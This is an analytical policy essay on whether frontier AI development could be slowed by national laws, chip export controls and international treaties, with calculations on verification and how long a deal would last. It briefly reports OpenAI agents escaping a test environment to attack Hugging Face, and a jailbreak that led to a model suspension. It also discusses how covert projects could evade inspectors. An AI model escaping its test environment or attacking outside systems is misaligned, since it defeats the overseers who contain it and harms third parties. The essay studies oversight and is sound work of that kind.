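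Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that this cannot be disproved, because anyone can say that a technology nobody built must not have been decisive. He adds that the peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but not on carts, even though they built wide paved roads. He has a stake in the argument as co-founder of the company Workshop Labs. His objection works against the broad claim that every society builds the same things, but it is weaker against the narrower rule about overwhelming advantages, which someone can test by deciding in advance which advantages count as overwhelming.

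Barnett and colleagues choose nuclear weapons as the true test. The countries with the strongest motives built them, but most of those that could have done so did not. Many of these, such as Japan and West Germany, had American protection, which gave them the main benefit of the bomb without having to build it. This suggests that countries may forgo frontier AI more readily if they can share in its benefits.

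The independent inventions show that one inventor's refusal rarely matters, which is a good reason to doubt that a single company can stop AI. But nobody was trying to stop Bell or Gray, so these cases don't show what happens when a government forbids the work. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* adds that societies may become better at acting together, which would make past failures a poor guide.

Barnett and colleagues also concede that delay may be possible. Their argument therefore counts against a permanent ban but has little bearing on a slowdown of several years.

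### Profit and military power together

The more serious objection is that no past case combined as much profit with as much military value as AI does. Nuclear weapons had no consumer market, and GM crops had no military use. Of the six cases, only encryption had both large commercial value and large security value, and its controls failed. But encryption was also free to copy, so the case cannot show whether the controls failed because of its value or because it could be copied freely. The money at stake is also far larger with AI. AI Impacts estimates that limits on nuclear power sometimes cost countries tens of billions of dollars a year, a small fraction of the $800 billion that the largest technology companies are putting into AI this year.

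Grace replies that people have often held back very valuable technologies. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacteria killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Many countries have, without any treaty, avoided genetically modifying humans, even though doing so might make them more competitive. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* reports that cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, but that opposition from scientists and environmental groups has prevented even small experiments.

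These examples show that people don't always build what is valuable. They don't fully answer the objection, though, because no single company could have collected most of that value. A drug company would not have earned much more by ending a pandemic a month earlier. But AI developers can charge for their product. AI Impacts calls this uncertainty about who stood to gain the biggest reason to doubt its own cases.

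Grace's answer to the military half of the objection is stronger. She asks whether building a dangerous AI would benefit a country at all, and uses a simple game to show when it would. Two countries each have 10 units of wealth, and building the AI costs 1. If only one country builds it, that country takes everything the other has. But if either builds it, there is a probability p that the AI destroys both countries, costing each of them its 10 units. A country that builds alone can therefore expect

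10(1 − p) − 10p − 1 = 9 − 20p

If p is above 45%, this is worse than the zero a country gets when neither builds. If its rival will build anyway, the country does better by building too, until p reaches 90%. Between 45% and 90%, each country wants to do whatever the other does.

AI researchers in a survey that Grace cites typically put the risk of human extinction at 5% to 10%, far below 45%. But in the game, extinction is no worse than losing everything to a rival. If it is ten times worse, the expected gain from building alone becomes 10(1 − p) − 100p − 1, which is negative once p exceeds about 8%. At the risk those researchers estimate, a government will race if it sees extinction and defeat as equally bad, but might hold back if it sees extinction as ten times worse and trusts its rival to hold back too.

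## Checking whom national laws and chip export controls can reach

A government that wants to hold back frontier AI can give orders to only some of the people who might build it. To predict what its rule will do, an analyst can list everyone who could continue the restricted work, then identify those the law binds and, among the rest, those who need chips or services the government controls. Everyone else can carry on as before. The rule holds back the world frontier only until one of them overtakes the developers who obeyed.

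The table applies this test to a US law against training more capable models.

| Who could continue | Does US law bind them? | Do they need inputs the US controls? | Could they advance the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US developers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese developers | No | Partly | Yes, after catching up |
| Developers in smaller states | No | Mostly | Only with American chips or clouds |
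| People running downloaded weights | Only those in the US, who are hard to find | No | No |

The law would cover most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of it, and all but Meta rent some of theirs to other companies.

Developers in smaller states have no good substitute for American chips. Somala and Bye (2026) calculate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia this year. The United States could therefore stop most developers in France or the Gulf by cutting off their chip supplies, though this would punish friendly countries.

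People who have already downloaded a model's weights can defeat limits on how people use AI, but without the chips to train a frontier model, they can do little to weaken limits on how fast AI advances.

### Rules on release and rules on development

Most proposed laws take effect when a developer wants to release a model. By then, the developer may have spent months using the model to help build its successor. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a test environment, so a rule on releases would not have prevented the attack. Blocking a release can help research for a while, because it frees the chips that would have served customers. But the developer also loses income that would have paid for new chips.

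| Instrument | Effect on public release | Effect on use inside the company | Effect on training the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Can stop it | None | None |
| Power to block a model | Can stop or reverse it | Stops it only if the order covers internal use | None, unless the order covers development |
| Limit on capability growth | Delays it | Can restrict it | Slows or stops it |
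| Liability | Makes it riskier | Makes it riskier if outsiders could suffer | Little |
| Chip controls | None | Limit it abroad | Slow it abroad |

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Outside testers would check every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. The government could block or reverse a model's release only because of these risks, and there would be protections against political favouritism. Amodei also wanted companies to protect their models' weights and report incidents promptly. Although he counts automated research as a danger, his main remedy is still to keep the model off the market.

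Anthropic circulated a more cautious draft bill in Congress. According to The Next Web, the bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the bill might make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release.

By December 4, members of Congress had put forward three stronger proposals, none of which is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

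Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Both rely on independent organisations for testing.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act allowed the government to suspend a model's development as well as its deployment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that developing, storing or deploying a model would contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model could therefore meet this definition without leaving the company.

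The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican, would do the most to slow development. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could limit how fast capabilities grow or how many resources go into developing frontier models. It could also require meaningful human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues think these powers would effectively let it ban fully automated AI research. In Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the sponsors promise civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models.

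The emergency powers would apply almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If effective compute keeps growing 15-fold a year, it will grow nearly 60-fold in that time.

The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. That would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face whether or not the developer had released the model. But a court can't collect more than a company owns, and it would struggle to collect anything from a foreign developer with no American assets.

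### What a limit on growth could look like

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes several rules that would directly restrict AI development. The simplest is a temporary pause, during which companies would have to use all their computing power to run existing models for outside customers. They would keep earning money but could not train new models.

A milder version would require them to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research whose results and code they publish. Publication discourages cheating, because a company that used the research share to improve its models would be paying for work its rivals could use. Auditors inside the company would check the percentages.

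That leaves 5% for making models more capable. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety work would help capabilities as much as another 5% would, so the effective share is 10%. For a company that had been using half its computing power for research, Greenblatt's equation implies that methods would improve about half as fast as before if research labour stayed the same. If AI agents did all the labour and their number shrank in proportion to the chips, methods would improve only a fifth as fast.

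Another option is to let companies use a model in AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days. The longer wait would affect research only to the extent that AI contributes to it, so people who disagree about the danger of recursive self-improvement might all accept it.

The AI Futures Project would ideally regulate risk itself, for instance by having outside assessors keep each company below a set chance of catastrophe per month. It concedes that such a rule would depend heavily on judgement, which companies could influence and a hostile government could abuse. A limit on computing power applies to every company in the same way and is easier to check.

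### State and European law

State laws on frontier AI, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, have so far mainly required disclosure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on making developers adopt and publish safety frameworks. Such laws help outsiders see what companies are doing but don't limit how fast companies can develop models.

A California bill introduced in December, SB 27, would restrict development itself. Starting on April 1, 2027, it would limit the percentage of computing power that the largest developers could use for frontier research and make them wait before using a new model in that research, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The bill covers companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past 12 months and have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations.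 Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, think it could slow AI development meaningfully.

Federal law could still override it. An earlier congressional draft, the Great American AI Act, would block state laws on model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). The draft covers only developers with revenue above $50 million, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, so a company with rich investors but no sales could train a frontier model without being covered.

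The European Union can regulate foreign developers that have European customers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. The Next Web put the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are a serious threat to a company that wants to sell in Europe, but a developer can give up European sales and keep training models in Texas. Some lawyers also told The Next Web that the law's research exemption prevents the Commission from regulating companies' internal tests, such as the one OpenAI's agents escaped from.

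### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Export rules have already led a company to take a frontier model off the market. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use on June 9, 2026, alongside the more restricted Mythos 5. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to block foreign nationals from both models. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the risk intelligence company RANE (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, perhaps because it could not quickly check who was a foreign national.

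The order reportedly followed a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Officials worried that China could use it to gain access to Mythos 5. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. Greenberg Traurig knows of no earlier case in which the United States used export controls this way.

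The case shows that a government can act within days if it already has the power and the developer controls access. Anthropic could not have switched off an open-weight model. But the government acted so quickly that customers lost access before anyone had published the evidence against the models. This makes it easier to understand Amodei's call that same month for protections against arbitrary decisions.

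The order probably had a much smaller effect on development. It may have disrupted research by keeping foreign staff away from the two models, but it didn't forbid American staff to use them or require Anthropic to stop training other models. By November, the company had launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the successors to those two models.

The White House has also acted on testing without waiting for Congress. Its SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's approval system as a formal version of what the administration already does. Such measures can take effect sooner than a law, but a later administration can drop them more easily.

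### What chip controls have achieved

American law does not bind Chinese developers, but the United States can limit their access to chips. Researchers usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports two estimates for China. One analyst counted chips, including smuggled ones and foreign chips that Chinese companies rent, and got 2.7 million. A colleague estimated the work those chips had to do and got 2.8 million. They did not share their numbers until both had finished, though the second analyst acknowledges that their errors may have cancelled out.

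Google has about 5 million chips, roughly a quarter of the world's total. The five largest American owners together have around 14 million, five times as many as China. The formula used for cancelled data centres gives a delay of about seven months for a fivefold shortage of computing power. China's actual lag is similar, but this may be a coincidence, because neither side puts all its chips into one model.

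Smuggling has weakened the controls considerably. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The lower figure is close to the number documented in indictments and investigative reports. The median is about a third of China's total computing power at the time, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

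Trade records give some independent evidence of chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, attributes the gap to smuggling, although customs records can differ for other reasons.

Chinese companies can also rent chips that stay abroad. Megaspeed, a company registered in Singapore, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. American investigators also suspect it of smuggling. When senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in December, he said he had not known that chips were reaching China through Megaspeed. Grunewald (2026) thinks in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and rented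 chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

If the United States had stopped all the smuggling, and China had lost a third of its computing power, the formula implies an extra lag of about two months. If the United States had also stopped the rentals, China would have lost half its computing power, and the extra lag would have been about three months in total. The shortage of chips would also have slowed Chinese research, so the lag would have kept growing.

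Rented chips are the larger gap in export controls for the future, because a licence that controls only where a chip goes does not restrict who uses it remotely. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian account of a South China Morning Post story, puts China's use of foreign clouds at 1 million H100-equivalents this year and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. By then, China could rent as much computing power as ChinaTalk's analysts think it has in total.

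The government can also loosen the controls. The Trump administration has permitted some sales of advanced AI chips to China. JD Supra's *AI Trends for 2026* describes a Republican bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, that would have Congress review the export licences. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports that Nvidia still supplied 34% of China's data-centre AI chips in the first half of 2026, against Huawei's 28%.

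Chip controls may be pushing China to build its own industry, as critics warn and Huawei's share suggests, but Huawei remains well behind Nvidia. It makes about a quarter as many AI chips, and its flagship has about a seventh of the performance. Huawei's manufacturer can't pack transistors as densely as Nvidia's can, because export controls deny it the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Somala and Bye do not expect Chinese versions of those machines until after 2030. Huawei plans to compensate with larger chips, bigger groups of linked chips and eventually vertically stacked circuits, but Somala and Bye still expect it to stay about four years behind until 2030.

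Satellite images suggest a similar gap in data centres. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026).

### Catching up by distillation

China is about four years behind in chips but only months behind in models. Smuggled and rented chips explain part of the difference. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, explains another part, because it requires access to the stronger model but not the chips that trained it.

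On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters. Distillation is indeed common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competing models.

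People disagree about how much distillation has helped China catch up. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason China has narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to close it if US companies stopped. That implies that without new American models and methods to copy, Chinese progress would fall to between a third and two-thirds of its present speed. These figures are judgements rather than measurements, and they combine the effect of distillation with that of borrowed and stolen algorithms.

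American law can make distillation harder but cannot forbid it in China. Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) describes a bill that would let AI companies share information about distillation attacks and coordinate their responses. If one company caught a customer copying its model, the others could look for the same customer. A developer can also keep its best model private, since outsiders cannot distill a model they cannot query. Blocking a release may therefore slow China even when it does not slow the company that built the model.

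Export controls and a crackdown on distillation may be having an effect. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, cites both measures and reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

### The argument that China will continue

The most common objection to a US slowdown is that China would carry on and take the lead. That lead could matter a great deal. Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines.

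The AI Futures Project offers several replies. China may also want AI to develop safely and may copy the American rules. If it doesn't, the United States can use part of its lead to slow down, then speed up again when China gets close. Slower American progress would also leave Chinese companies with less to copy. Finally, American companies can't yet protect their models from the most capable foreign spies, so if they race ahead, China might get the results almost immediately. A slower pace would give them time to improve their security and could leave the United States with a larger lead later.

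The first reply is a hope that a government can't rely on. The others are stronger, but they support only a limited slowdown. If the United States halted completely and resumed once China drew level, it would delay the frontier by about a year, minus any catch-up from an overhang. If the US halt were permanent, China would take the lead.

The table shows how much later China would develop a capability that US companies would otherwise have reached in one year. It assumes that China needs a year to close the present gap and then continues at the same speed.

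| US lead today | China's speed, compared with the earlier US speed | When China reaches the capability | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | One third | After 4 years | 3 years |
| 6 months | One half | After 3 years | 2 years |
| 8 months | Two thirds | After 2.5 years | 1.5 years |

These delays are probably overestimated, because Chinese developers would speed up as their own AI systems took over more research. They could also hire researchers who had lost their jobs in America. If they stole the weights of the best American models on the day of the halt, the two-year delay in the middle row would shrink to one year. Tighter chip controls would lengthen the delays.

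A partial slowdown may be a better use of the lead. Suppose China could advance at only half of America's current speed without American help. US companies could then halve their own speed. Chinese developers could narrow the gap by copying, but they could not overtake US companies without getting faster themselves. A capability now one year away would arrive in two years. The SAFE AI Act would give CAISI the power to set such a limit, though CAISI would probably have to adjust it often as China's speed changed.

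Timing also matters, because the United States can use up its lead only once. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive limits would be worthwhile once companies would rather lose all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members disagree about whether to impose such limits now, but all want a trial of milder ones so that regulators can learn to run them. The project expects national rules to gain a year or so at most, whereas an agreement that also bound China could gain years or even decades.

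## Testing whether an international halt could be verified and would last

A national limit stops being useful once a foreign rival catches up. An agreement between the United States and China would remove that time limit, but each government would need good evidence that the other was complying, possibly for decades.

Two groups have worked out such an agreement in detail. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, published the full text of a draft treaty. It would stop frontier progress for as long as the danger lasts. Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would let progress continue under joint supervision until superintelligence arrives in 2040.

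### A treaty that stops large training runs

The draft treaty would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations, about 1/940 of GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 could go ahead only if American and Chinese inspectors, both present at the site, approved them in writing, and only with methods on an approved list. Anyone could do smaller runs freely. People could keep using the models they have, but nobody could retrain an existing model with more than 10^23 operations. Inspectors couldn't recall the many existing models with public weights, but they could prevent large upgrades.

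To enforce these limits, each country would move every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into a monitored site. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so the rule would affect few private individuals. The threshold follows from the compute limits, because 16 H100s running efficiently take about a week to reach the lower limit of 10^22 operations and two years to reach the upper limit of 10^24. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would reach the upper limit in 12 days, and one of 100,000 in less than three hours.

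Inspectors would therefore have to find the biggest clusters almost immediately. Scher and colleagues plan to monitor all clusters above 10,000 H100s by the end of the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They allow two years for the rest, although the treaty text gives countries only 120 days to register everything.

The treaty also restricts research, because better methods would soon make the chip limit useless. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. To keep pace, the 16-chip limit would have to shrink to about five chips after one year and to less than one after three. At the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, the limit would have to fall below one chip in about 19 months. Inspectors would then have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which the treaty's drafters consider wrong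 even if possible.

The ban would cover research into more efficient ways to train general-purpose models, ways to spread training across many small sites, and better AI chips. Work on specific uses, such as self-driving cars or medical diagnosis, could continue. To find violations, governments would interview researchers, track where they work, place auditors in risky organisations and offer asylum to whistleblowers. The leading companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, and perhaps only a few hundred are critical to frontier development, so inspectors could follow many of them. But the drafters admit that it would be hard to catch a handful of researchers using ordinary computers to work on an entirely different approach to AI.

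One of the draft's assumptions is already out of date. Checking that nobody is training a new model is much easier than checking what people are doing with an existing one. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously good enough at research for this difference to matter. METR now attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI systems that help with research, so a treaty signed today would have to control how companies use their models as well as how they train them.

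### Who could order an inspection or a strike

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the treaty by consensus. Any country could request a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to open it within 24 hours of the council's approval. But since approval requires consensus, either council member could veto an inspection on its own soil. A veto would look suspicious, and both countries would keep using satellites and spies, but the council could not formally find either country in breach without that country's agreement.

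The draft partly makes up for this by letting any member act alone on credible evidence. A country would normally start with sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, it could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. The other members would promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression. That promise is believable if the target is a small country, but much less so if it is the United States or China, which could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

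A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters first. It could still be attacked if it tried to build superintelligence afterwards.

Scher and colleagues admit several other drawbacks. The world would give up the benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, and AI companies and their investors would lose money. Inspections could leak military or commercial secrets. Governments could also abuse the power to monitor computing and track researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present race is more likely to lead to authoritarian rule, because between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence. They also acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

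### Plan A, in which computing power keeps growing

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed deal, would work. The article's author, Scott Alexander, wrote some of the plan's text, so he is not a neutral source. The United States and China would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, then track down existing chips and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that each side could audit. They would set a limit on AI capabilities and raise it together.

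During the early 2030s, most of the improvement in AI would come from more computing power, while regulators held back new algorithms. The plan would slow AI down this way because governments can count and guard chips, whereas ideas are hard to keep secret. Extra computing power would also let developers choose safer but less efficient designs, such as models that reason in plain language that people can check.

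*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, describes a plan for developers to pause in the mid-2030s at models about as capable as the best human experts. They would keep these models in secured data centres and use them to work out how to build superintelligence safely. Each country would regulate its own companies, so the plan does not require a global regulator. Companies would have to publish their frontier research, and public logs would show research activity in real time, so other governments and rival companies could check what they were doing.

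The two designs thus treat research in opposite ways. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter argued that free publication would probably spread an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. This commenter wanted American and Chinese officials inside each other's laboratories, and security clearances for the researchers. Another commenter objected that if only the two governments learned of such an algorithm, each could run it in secret. Keeping research secret would therefore make cheating harder for small groups but leave the two most powerful governments best placed to do it.

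### A cap on data-centre power

*Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* describes a simpler deal that caps new data-centre power. The two countries would declare every site of a gigawatt or more, keep an inventory of chips and memory, and admit inspectors at short notice. Smaller AI powers could join and build enough data-centre capacity to serve their own people.

Sites this large are easy to find, but a gigawatt is a coarse unit. An H100 draws 700 watts, so a site just below the declaration limit could run about a million of them after allowing for cooling. At the efficiency assumed in the draft treaty, those chips would perform 10^24 operations in less than 20 minutes. Companies could also replace old chips with ones that do more work per watt. A power cap would therefore not verify a halt, though it is a reasonable first agreement for two governments that want to test each other's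 honesty.

| | Draft treaty | Plan A | Power cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Bans new runs above 10^24 operations | Raises a shared capability ceiling in steps | No direct limit |
| Chips | Monitors every cluster above 16 H100s | Adds many more at jointly monitored sites | Limits the power of new data centres |
| Research | Bans methods that make training more efficient | Requires publication, but restricts dangerous methods | No limit |
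| Response to cheating | Sanctions, then sabotage or strikes | Rival destroys the data centres built under the deal | Not specified |
| End | When there is a long record of solving safety problems | Superintelligence in 2040 | Not specified |

### What inspectors would have to establish

Inspectors need to know how many chips exist and where they are, whether the declared sites contain all of them, and what the chips at those sites are doing.

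New chips are the easiest to count. According to Scher and colleagues, Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the smallest circuits. Inspectors at a few factories could record each chip before it reaches a customer. But China's supply chain is growing, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too.

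Existing chips are harder to find. Inspectors can start with sales records, then look for buildings that use unusual amounts of power. Intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s, but below about 100 the search may become quite difficult. A government could disguise a data centre as another heavy user of electricity, such as an aluminium smelter, so the draft treaty suggests visiting smelters. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats satellite pictures as an independent check on what companies publish, to be used alongside other methods.

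Smuggling makes the starting count of chips uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives low and high estimates of the number smuggled into China that differ by 1.3 million, enough for a large secret project. Many of the smuggled chips probably run in ordinary commercial data centres, but inspectors would depend on the Chinese authorities to declare them.

Inspectors can see what chips are doing by tapping the cables that connect them. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes how this could work without giving away secrets. The operator commits to a record of its computations in advance, so it can't change the record later. Inspectors then choose entries at random and check them against the captured traffic, partly by rerunning the computations on trusted machines. The checks take place on equipment with no outside connection to keep the data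 from leaking.

Random checks can catch false entries even when they are rare. If 1% of the entries are false, checking 300 gives inspectors a 95% chance of catching at least one. If the operator falsifies only 0.1%, they have to check about 3,000 for the same chance. But sampling only covers computations that the inspectors' equipment can monitor, so it can't detect a hidden data centre.

Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that tapping the traffic between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price. Traffic between chips inside the building is much heavier, and Cankaya expects that taps there will need to be phased in. Inspectors could also take the cruder step of replacing the fast cables between chips with slow ones, because training usually requires much faster connections than running a finished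 model does.

*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* estimates that the first verification equipment would cost several billion dollars, plus 0.1% to 1% of the price of each new data centre, so cost is not the main obstacle. Astral Codex Ten expects the equipment to take one or two years to develop. Security features built into the chips could eventually replace many on-site inspectors, but Scher and colleagues think versions able to resist a capable government are two to five years away.

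### Why the job gets harder as the stock of chips grows

Inspectors must account for 99% of chips to rule out one hidden chip in every 100, and 99.9% to rule out one in every 1,000.

Suppose that a secret project becomes dangerous once it has 100,000 H100-equivalents. About 20 million exist today, based on Google's share of the world total, so inspectors would have to account for 99.5% of them. If the stock grew a hundredfold and the danger threshold stayed the same, they would have to account for 99.995%.

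New chips are easier to track than old ones because inspectors can follow them from the factory, but the inspectors' error rate still has to fall as the number of chips grows. If they lose track of one new chip in 1,000, they lose 1,000 chips out of a million and a million out of a billion. The draft treaty avoids much of this problem because it lets the council limit chip production. Plan A makes the problem worse because it involves building so many chips.

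### What a covert project could achieve

The Plan A team's median estimate is that a competent covert Chinese government project could divert about 0.5% of the world's AI computing power. The team thinks an American project could probably divert a similar share, but has studied that case less closely. Astral Codex Ten assumes a more pessimistic 1.5% of chips are hidden, and reports that the project would still need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better versions of themselves.

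In Plan A's worked example, Chinese officials smuggle chips to a site beneath a hydroelectric dam, where they gather about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The rest of the world has about 200 million, half of them used for AI research, so the covert project has 1/200 as much research compute as the open projects combined. If it had as much research labour as they do, including AI labour, Greenblatt's equation implies that its software would improve at about 9% of their speed. It would need about 11 years to do what they do in one, and longer if it had fewer researchers or AI agents.

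Published research would greatly help a covert project, though. One member of the Plan A team estimates that 38% of all progress would leak to covert projects in usable form if companies published their methods. The estimate falls to 24% if only selected auditors could see the methods and report on them, and to 7% under the strictest secrecy. The same team member estimates a risk of about 20% that a covert project overtakes the deal's participants, or comes close enough to force them to abandon the deal.

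Kokotajlo argues that if a small hidden project with half a million chips could produce superintelligence in two years, the leading companies, with vastly more chips, could do so in months. Anyone who believes this should therefore be even more frightened of the present race. That is a fair reply to someone who prefers racing to a deal, but if small projects are that powerful, a deal would be dangerous too.

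### How long an agreement would last

One of Plan A's authors estimates that the deal has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously weakening within its first ten years. If the risk is the same every year, call it h, then:

(1 − h)^10 = 0.5, so h = 1 − 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 6.7%

At that rate, the deal has a 71% chance of lasting five years, a 25% chance of lasting 20 and a 12.5% chance of lasting 30. The estimate is a judgement about Plan A, and the draft treaty might be more or less durable. If the treaty's risk were similar, a halt intended to last several decades would probably end too soon. An agreement would need an annual risk of about 2.3% to have an even chance of lasting 30 years.

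Astral Codex Ten cites the New START nuclear treaty, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026. A change of president, a war over Taiwan or a false accusation of cheating could end an AI agreement just as easily. The risk of collapse probably also changes from year to year. It might fall as inspectors gain experience, or rise as superintelligence becomes easier to build.

Plan A aims for 2040 instead of waiting indefinitely, mainly because a deal might lapse before anyone has made good use of it. Scher and colleagues worry more about restarting too early, because they doubt that researchers can make superintelligence safe on a schedule.

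### The danger of restarting with more chips

Forethought, a research organisation that broadly supports Plan A, has published the most detailed criticism of it. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that making a deal that later broke down would be much more dangerous than never making one.

Plan A would hold back software from about 2030, just before an intelligence explosion, but let computing power keep growing. By 2033, the world would have about 100 times as much computing power as in 2030. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so a hundredfold increase would make it about 25 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033. By 2040, computing power would have grown by roughly another factor of 100, and the explosion would be about 600 times faster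 than in 2030, taking less than a day.

At the constant annual risk calculated above, a deal that started in 2030 would have a 19% chance of ending in its first three years and a 31% chance of ending between 2033 and 2040, when any explosion would be at least 25 times faster.

Unused algorithms would add to this overhang. Companies could still discover new algorithms and would have to publish them, but regulators would forbid the use of dangerous ones. A country that broke the deal could start using all the forbidden algorithms at once. More companies and countries would also become able to cheat during the 2030s, as they acquired enough chips and knowledge.

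Forethought expects the pause to be unstable, because a country that cheated successfully might have superintelligence within a week, and a country that feared this would be tempted to cheat first. It also expects that if the deal collapsed and everyone raced, people would have far less time to notice something going wrong.

How much this matters depends on what would happen without a deal. If an uncontrolled intelligence explosion were 99% likely to kill everyone anyway, making it faster could hardly increase the risk. But if a chip shortage would otherwise have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10%, Plan A would create a new danger. Forethought still thinks the plan's basic logic is sound and that AI will have to slow down at some point.

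### Mutual destruction of data centres

Plan A acknowledges this problem and proposes that, if the deal breaks down, each side destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal began. Both countries would then have roughly the computing power they had before the deal.

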